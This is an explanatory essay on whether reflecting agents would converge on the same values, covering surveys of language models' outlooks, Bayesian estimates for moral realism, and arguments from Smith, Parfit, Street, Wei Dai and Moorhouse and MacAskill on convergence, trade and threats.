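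Lopez-Sola and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of newer models. Their survey covered eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers all matched on about half of the 119 positions. All eight models' answers favoured cooperation and harmony with nature, and treated society as unjust. The answers differed on whether morality has a transcendent source, and only those from the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B put the group before the individual.

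On a separate questionnaire, the models rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive than people do. To look for the cause, Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared two versions of the older model Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text gave ratings within the human range on all three. The version that Meta had further trained as an assistant gave lower ratings, close to those of the other eight models. So models may agree partly because companies train them to do much the same job, and not only because of the writing they all learned from.

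## What convergence would show about ethics

Suppose Ruth, Dev and a thousand other agents start with very different motives, and by the time they finish editing themselves, all of them want to relieve suffering wherever it occurs. They may have discovered something about ethics, but their agreement could also have a more ordinary cause. The language models that favoured cooperation had learned from much the same writing and had similar jobs, which could explain why they agreed whether or not cooperation is good.

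### Four explanations of agreement

Agents that converge may have found a moral truth. If suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks about it, careful agents might all discover this, much as surveyors with good instruments agree on the height of a hill.

Ruth and Dev may instead agree because they started out alike. They have the same kind of nervous system, and both learned as toddlers that other children cry when hurt, so they could have been close to agreement before they began reflecting.

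Strategic pressures can also make agents alike, as when nobody will lend to a person who doesn't mind breaking promises. The results can be hard to tell from morality. The forum post *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?* imagines two AIs, Angel-4 and DeepSaint-2, that both decide against occupying many star systems, but for different reasons. Angel-4's reason might be acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other. An observer who saw only the empty star systems could easily credit Angel-4 with moral scruples.

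Finally, the idealisation may already have contained the answer, for example if every agent had to spend years imagining strangers' pain.

Each of the duller explanations suggests an experiment:

| Suspected cause of the agreement | What to change |
|---|---|
| Shared origin | Start with agents that have a different history |
| Strategic pressure | Let agents revise where nobody can reward or threaten them |
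| The idealisation | Use a different procedure for revising motives |

Agreement that survived all three changes would be better evidence of a moral truth.

### How much agreement should count

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Suppose Dev gives it a probability of 0.2, and thinks that if it is true, reflecting agents will converge with probability 0.8. He also thinks they would converge with probability 0.6 if it were false, because the agents he has in mind are all human. He then learns that they have converged. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of realism is now

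(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25.

He has learned very little, because he expected agreement either way. Now suppose the agents' histories differ so much that the probability of convergence would be only 0.1 if realism were false. The same calculation gives 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 0.67.

Independent starting points therefore matter much more than the number of agents. Another thousand people from Ruth's town would hardly change the 0.6, but a few creatures with a separate history might lower it a lot.

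The 0.8 is also open to question because it concerns what agents come to want, and some realists think an agent could know the moral truth without caring about it. If Dev agreed and lowered the 0.8 to 0.3, even convergence among very different agents would raise his confidence only to 0.43.

### Smith and the history of moral argument

Michael Smith expects fully rational agents to want the same things, and he thinks that talk about reasons presupposes this agreement. If he is right, when Ruth tells Dev that he has a reason to help a stranger, she is implicitly predicting that they would both want him to help if they were fully rational. If that prediction is wrong, there would be no reasons of the kind she meant.

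Smith is optimistic partly because of history, as Hassan explains in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. Smith argues that people once disagreed about slavery as stubbornly as they now disagree about other things, and that moral argument helped to end the disagreement. He thinks the best explanation is that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reasoning can reveal. Michael Huemer defends a similar argument and says slavery ended because it was unjust.

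Hassan grants the historical trend for the sake of argument, although the World Values Survey suggests that values have recently been diverging. He then looks for causes of agreement other than good reasons. People concede more to speakers they find attractive. In one study, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when an attractive woman made it. People also dislike standing out. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary spot of light that appeared to move in a dark room. Their accounts of its movement differed widely at first but became more alike when they had to describe what they saw to the group.

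Power can also produce agreement. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill note that many countries gave up the slave trade under pressure from Britain. They also describe how the American government put intense pressure on the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, which the Church had defended as part of its religion. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

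Arguments may still sometimes persuade people for good reasons. But, as Hassan concludes, Smith and Huemer need a detailed history of how people changed their minds, not just the fact that they came to agree. Bernard Williams thought that even a complete history wouldn't help. He allowed that humans might converge in ethics, but denied that the way things are could explain that convergence, as he thought it could in science. He would presumably put the probability of convergence without moral truth much higher than 0.1.

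### Parfit's mountain

Derek Parfit hoped that people would agree under ideal conditions. Someone who rejects a view because he is misinformed or biased is no great threat to it. Disagreement is more worrying when he has the same evidence as the person who holds the view and his judgment is usually as good. Parfit feared that this kind of disagreement might undermine the belief that anything matters at all. According to *On What Matters, Volume III*, a review of his last volume in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he was deeply unsettled by his differences with philosophers such as Williams and Street, and tried to show that some of them agreed with him despite appearances.

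Parfit made his main attempt at reconciliation in the first volume of *On What Matters*, which *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) summarises. In his improved version of Kantianism, people follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. Parfit argued that these are the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best, so Kantians should agree with consequentialists, who judge by results. He thought that they are also very probably the principles nobody could reasonably reject, in which case contractualists would agree too. He described the three groups as "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

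Parfit's argument needs the premise that everyone has reasons to want whatever is best from an impartial point of view, and that other considerations don't decisively outweigh these reasons. An egoist won't accept this premise. If she did, she would already accept most of the conclusion before the argument began, so the answer may be built into the idealisation. Some Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists have also complained that Parfit misrepresents their view.

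Baumann grants the agreement anyway but objects that it covers only which acts are right. A consequentialist will say that lying to Ruth is wrong because of its consequences, and a Kantian that it is wrong because the liar couldn't will everyone to act on his principle. They agree that the lie is wrong but contradict each other about why. Philosophers of science face a similar problem when rival theories fit exactly the same observations. Some conclude that nobody should believe either theory's claims about unobservable things. Baumann thinks a critic of moral realism can argue the same way.

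An agent's reasons for following its principles matter a great deal if it can edit its motives. Two agents could follow the same principles in every situation they have ever met and still have different final goals. For example, one might keep promises for the sake of the results and the other out of respect for persons. Each could edit itself to strengthen its own goal, and the two might then act differently in a new situation.

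### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street asks realists to explain why the values favoured by natural selection would coincide with the true ones. She points out that people nearly everywhere think they have reason to survive, look after their children and return favours. Natural selection would have favoured these attitudes, because an ancestor who attacked her children or sought out predators would have left few descendants. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that circumstances sometimes demanded killing another man's infants, and mothers might not hold it against them. Humans who had evolved more like social insects might hardly care about their own survival except when it was useful to the community.

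If values are true independently of what evolution led people to value, realists have to explain how evolution is related to those truths. If they say there is no relation, then human values could match the truths only by extraordinary luck, so most of what people value is probably mistaken.

Street argues that people can't rely on reflection to correct evolution's influence on their values, because reflecting means testing some value judgments against others, and evolution influenced all of them. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. This problem has made choosing difficult for Ruth since her first evening with the kit. For a realist, it also removes the main reason to expect careful choosing to lead to the truth.

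Realists can instead say that evolution favoured creatures that recognised moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science because a simpler explanation is available. Pulling her hand off a hot stove helps a person survive, and thinking she should return favours helps her because others then help her again. This explanation works equally well whether or not her belief is true.

Some realists defend the claim that moral attitudes track moral facts. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this claim fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can escape the Darwinian dilemma by one side if a particular normative claim is true and by the other if it is false. Either way, he says, the dilemma adds nothing to their existing worries about moral knowledge. But realists would still have to know whether the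 normative claim is true to say which escape works.

Pain looks like the realist's best example, but Street replies with a dilemma. If pain is a sensation that a creature could enjoy and seek out, it isn't plausible that a patient who has come to enjoy it still has a reason to stop it. If disliking is part of what makes it pain, then its badness depends on the creature's attitude. Realists can accept this dependence and say they meant only that value is independent of beliefs and judgments, not of how an experience feels to the creature that has it. That seems a fair reply, but it makes their realism much less ambitious.

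Her account also affects which agents Dev should count as independent. Creatures on another planet would share no ancestors with Ruth, but they might still have evolved to avoid injury, protect their young and repay help. If they agreed with her about these things, similar evolutionary pressures could explain it. The most informative agents would be ones that neither evolved under such pressures nor learned from creatures that did. The studies so far have included no such agents.

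### Convergence without independent truths

Street uses constructivism to illustrate how a theory can avoid the dilemma. On the version she describes, whether Ruth has a reason to do something depends on whether Ruth would judge that she had one in reflective equilibrium, the state in which her judgments fit together after she has tested them against each other. Ruth can therefore be wrong about her reasons now. For example, her judgment that strangers from the next town deserve worse treatment is mistaken if it wouldn't survive a test against the rest of what she values.

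A constructivist can therefore accept both that evolution shaped human values by accident and that all humans would converge. If they did, it would be true for each of them that other people's agony gives a reason to help. This would have been false if humans had all evolved like Street's lions and kept the lions' values on reflection. Convergence would then mean that the same ethical truths hold for all humans, but those truths would still depend on what humans value. Convergence would not refute constructivism, and a failure to converge would not either, because Street already accepts that a coherent Caligula has his own reasons.

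### Wei Dai's six alternatives

Wei Dai says that he is much less certain about metaethics than most people seem to be. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, he lists the possibilities he takes seriously, with rough labels from academic philosophy. Only his first alternative predicts a universal attractor:

| Dai's alternative | His label | Universal attractor? |
|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover and follow them | Realist and internalist | Yes, apart from a few paperclip maximisers |
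| There are such facts, but they move only part of each mind | Realist and externalist | Partly, since agents share moral values and keep personal ones |
| There are only facts about how to turn emotions, drives and conflicting wishes into consistent preferences | Relativist | No, since the same method gives different agents different results |
| There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection settles | Subjectivist | No, since each person has her own end point |
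| Reflection doesn't settle, and may depend on whether someone drank coffee first | Moral anti-realist | No, not even for one person |
| There are no facts about what is rational either | Normative anti-realist | No |

He leaves out agreement that agents reach by bargaining, because he is asking what they should value and not how they should compromise.

An alternative that doesn't predict an attractor may still allow one. A commenter notes that most intelligent beings could share preferences for evolutionary reasons even if there were no facts about what they should value. Another suggests that there could be a single set of values for humans but none for all intelligent beings, in which case the attractor's basin would include only humans. The alternatives also differ on whether an agent's final values can be mistaken. On the third, there is a correct method of reflection, so someone who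 reached a reflective equilibrium by the wrong method could end up with values that are wrong for her. On the fourth, there is no correct method, so it is hard to say what her mistake would be.

### Whether a stable end point is a good one

Suppose Dev edits himself so that he feels certain his values are right. He would then keep those values on further reflection, but the same edit would have made him just as certain of any others, so his certainty is not evidence that they are good.

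A constructivist can answer that Dev's values have to survive a real test against his other values, and that his certainty prevents such a test. This answer works only while he still has other values to test them against. An agent that values only paperclips has no other values that could conflict with that one, so it passes. Realists avoid this problem because they think an agent can be stable and mistaken, but they need some sign other than stability that an end point is right.

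Convergence is not a reliable form of that sign, because false ideas can also attract agents. It would show that the agents did more than approve of whatever they had, since otherwise they would have stayed where they started. But Moorhouse and MacAskill describe ideas, which they compare to black holes, that a person is likely to adopt after merely considering them and that then discourage any further change. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance a year of adopting one such idea and never gives it up. After 500 years, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, of them will hold it, whatever they believed at first, so even the 0.1 in Dev's calculation could be too low.

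Agreement among agents would be more reassuring if, after settling on their values, they could still seriously consider rival values and say what was wrong with them. It would also mean more if the agents returned to it after someone had talked them out of it.

### If agents never agree

Failure to converge would count against realism, but not decisively. With Dev's original numbers, agents would fail to converge with probability 0.2 if realism were true and 0.4 if it were false, so seeing them fail would lower his confidence in realism from 0.2 to about 0.11. For the agents with very different histories, the probability of failure if realism were false is 0.9 instead of 0.4, and his confidence would fall to about 0.05. It would fall to zero only if he thought, as Smith does, that moral truth requires convergence.

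Many realists think moral realism could be true even if reflecting agents didn't converge. Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that realism claims only that some objective moral truths exist. Even if rational people disagreed forever about whether to give away 20 or 30 per cent of a salary, that wouldn't cast doubt on whether torturing children for fun is wrong. Disagreement about torture itself would be more serious, which is why Caligula is troubling.

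*An Alternative to Relativism* describes a bolder position, divergentism. Its supporters hold that a moral belief can be true for everyone even if inquirers who overlooked nothing, made no mistakes and knew this about each other would still disagree about it. This is consistent, because a claim can be true even if not everyone can find that out. But if Ruth and Dev had both reasoned perfectly and reached opposite conclusions, Ruth would have no way to tell which of them was right. *A New Route from Moral Disagreement to Moral Skepticism* (Risberg and Tersman, 2019) discusses this kind of threat, in which moral facts exist but deep disagreement prevents people from knowing them.

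### Whether society would converge, and trade if it didn't

Even if there is a moral truth, people might not find it or act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to hold accurate moral views and be moved by them, given good conditions for reflection. They look for a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who gives to a hospital and would keep giving after learning that something else was better lacks this desire.

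They think such convergence is unlikely, and aren't reassured by how much people agree today. Much of this agreement concerns useful means, such as good health. With better technology, someone who values only pleasure might want lives of constant bliss with hardly any desires, and someone who values satisfied desires would find those lives nearly worthless.

People have also reflected very little so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would agree after much more reflection. Two walkers who leave the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. This comparison doesn't show whether there is an attractor, however. If two people who start together take one-metre steps east or west at random, they will typically be about 140 metres apart after 10,000 steps. If something also draws each of them a tenth of the way back to the same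 spot at every step, they will typically stay about three metres apart however long they walk.

Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore consider what might draw people to the same moral view. If moral realism is true, something may pull people's beliefs toward the correct view, but that view could strike most people as alien. If believing it would automatically motivate them, they may prefer not to learn it, just as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If believing it wouldn't automatically motivate them, they may learn it and carry on as before. If realism is false, there is no such pull, so even two people who both want to maximise happiness would have nothing to guide them to agreement on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

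Some readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill's drafts were more hopeful, and thought that even a dictator would probably work out what was good and do it. People also might not need to agree so exactly. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. If many different futures would be nearly as good as the best, rough agreement about pain and happiness could be enough. The argument against convergence on motives in general would still stand, but it would matter much less.

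Wealth may also help, since people who already have everything they want for themselves might spend the rest on others. So far, however, billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the roughly $800 billion that their $16 trillion would earn at a 5 per cent return. Future people may also find selfish uses for any amount of money, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

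Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, he can start recycling in return for her not littering, and both will think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with ordinary values could keep the Milky Way while a minority who want as much happiness as possible take the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wants without changing its final goals.

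Groups with different goals gain more from trade when they can pursue both goals at once. Suppose one group values bliss, another values wisdom, and each controls half of all resources. If they act separately, each gets 50 per cent of what it could have achieved with all the resources. If they create a society whose members are 90 per cent as blissful and 90 per cent as wise as possible, each gets 90 per cent. Two groups that worship different gods can't do this, because worshipping both gods at once would satisfy neither group, so they stay at 50 per cent even though their values look more alike. Agents whose values partly converge can therefore have less to gain from trade than agents whose values differ more.

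Threats could undo these gains. If Bob hates cruelty to animals, Alice can threaten to mistreat some unless he pays her. Suppose 90 per cent of resources go to good things, 5 per cent go to carrying out threats, and a unit spent on harm counts 20 times as much as a unit spent on good. The total value is then 90 − 100 = −10. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely, and that people publish little on the subject for fear of encouraging threats.

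Trade also helps only those whose welfare matters to someone with something to trade. Most people might care very little about the digital minds they create to serve them, but a minority who did care could pay them to treat those minds better, perhaps cheaply. If a few people held all the power and none of them cared about digital minds, nobody would pay for better treatment.
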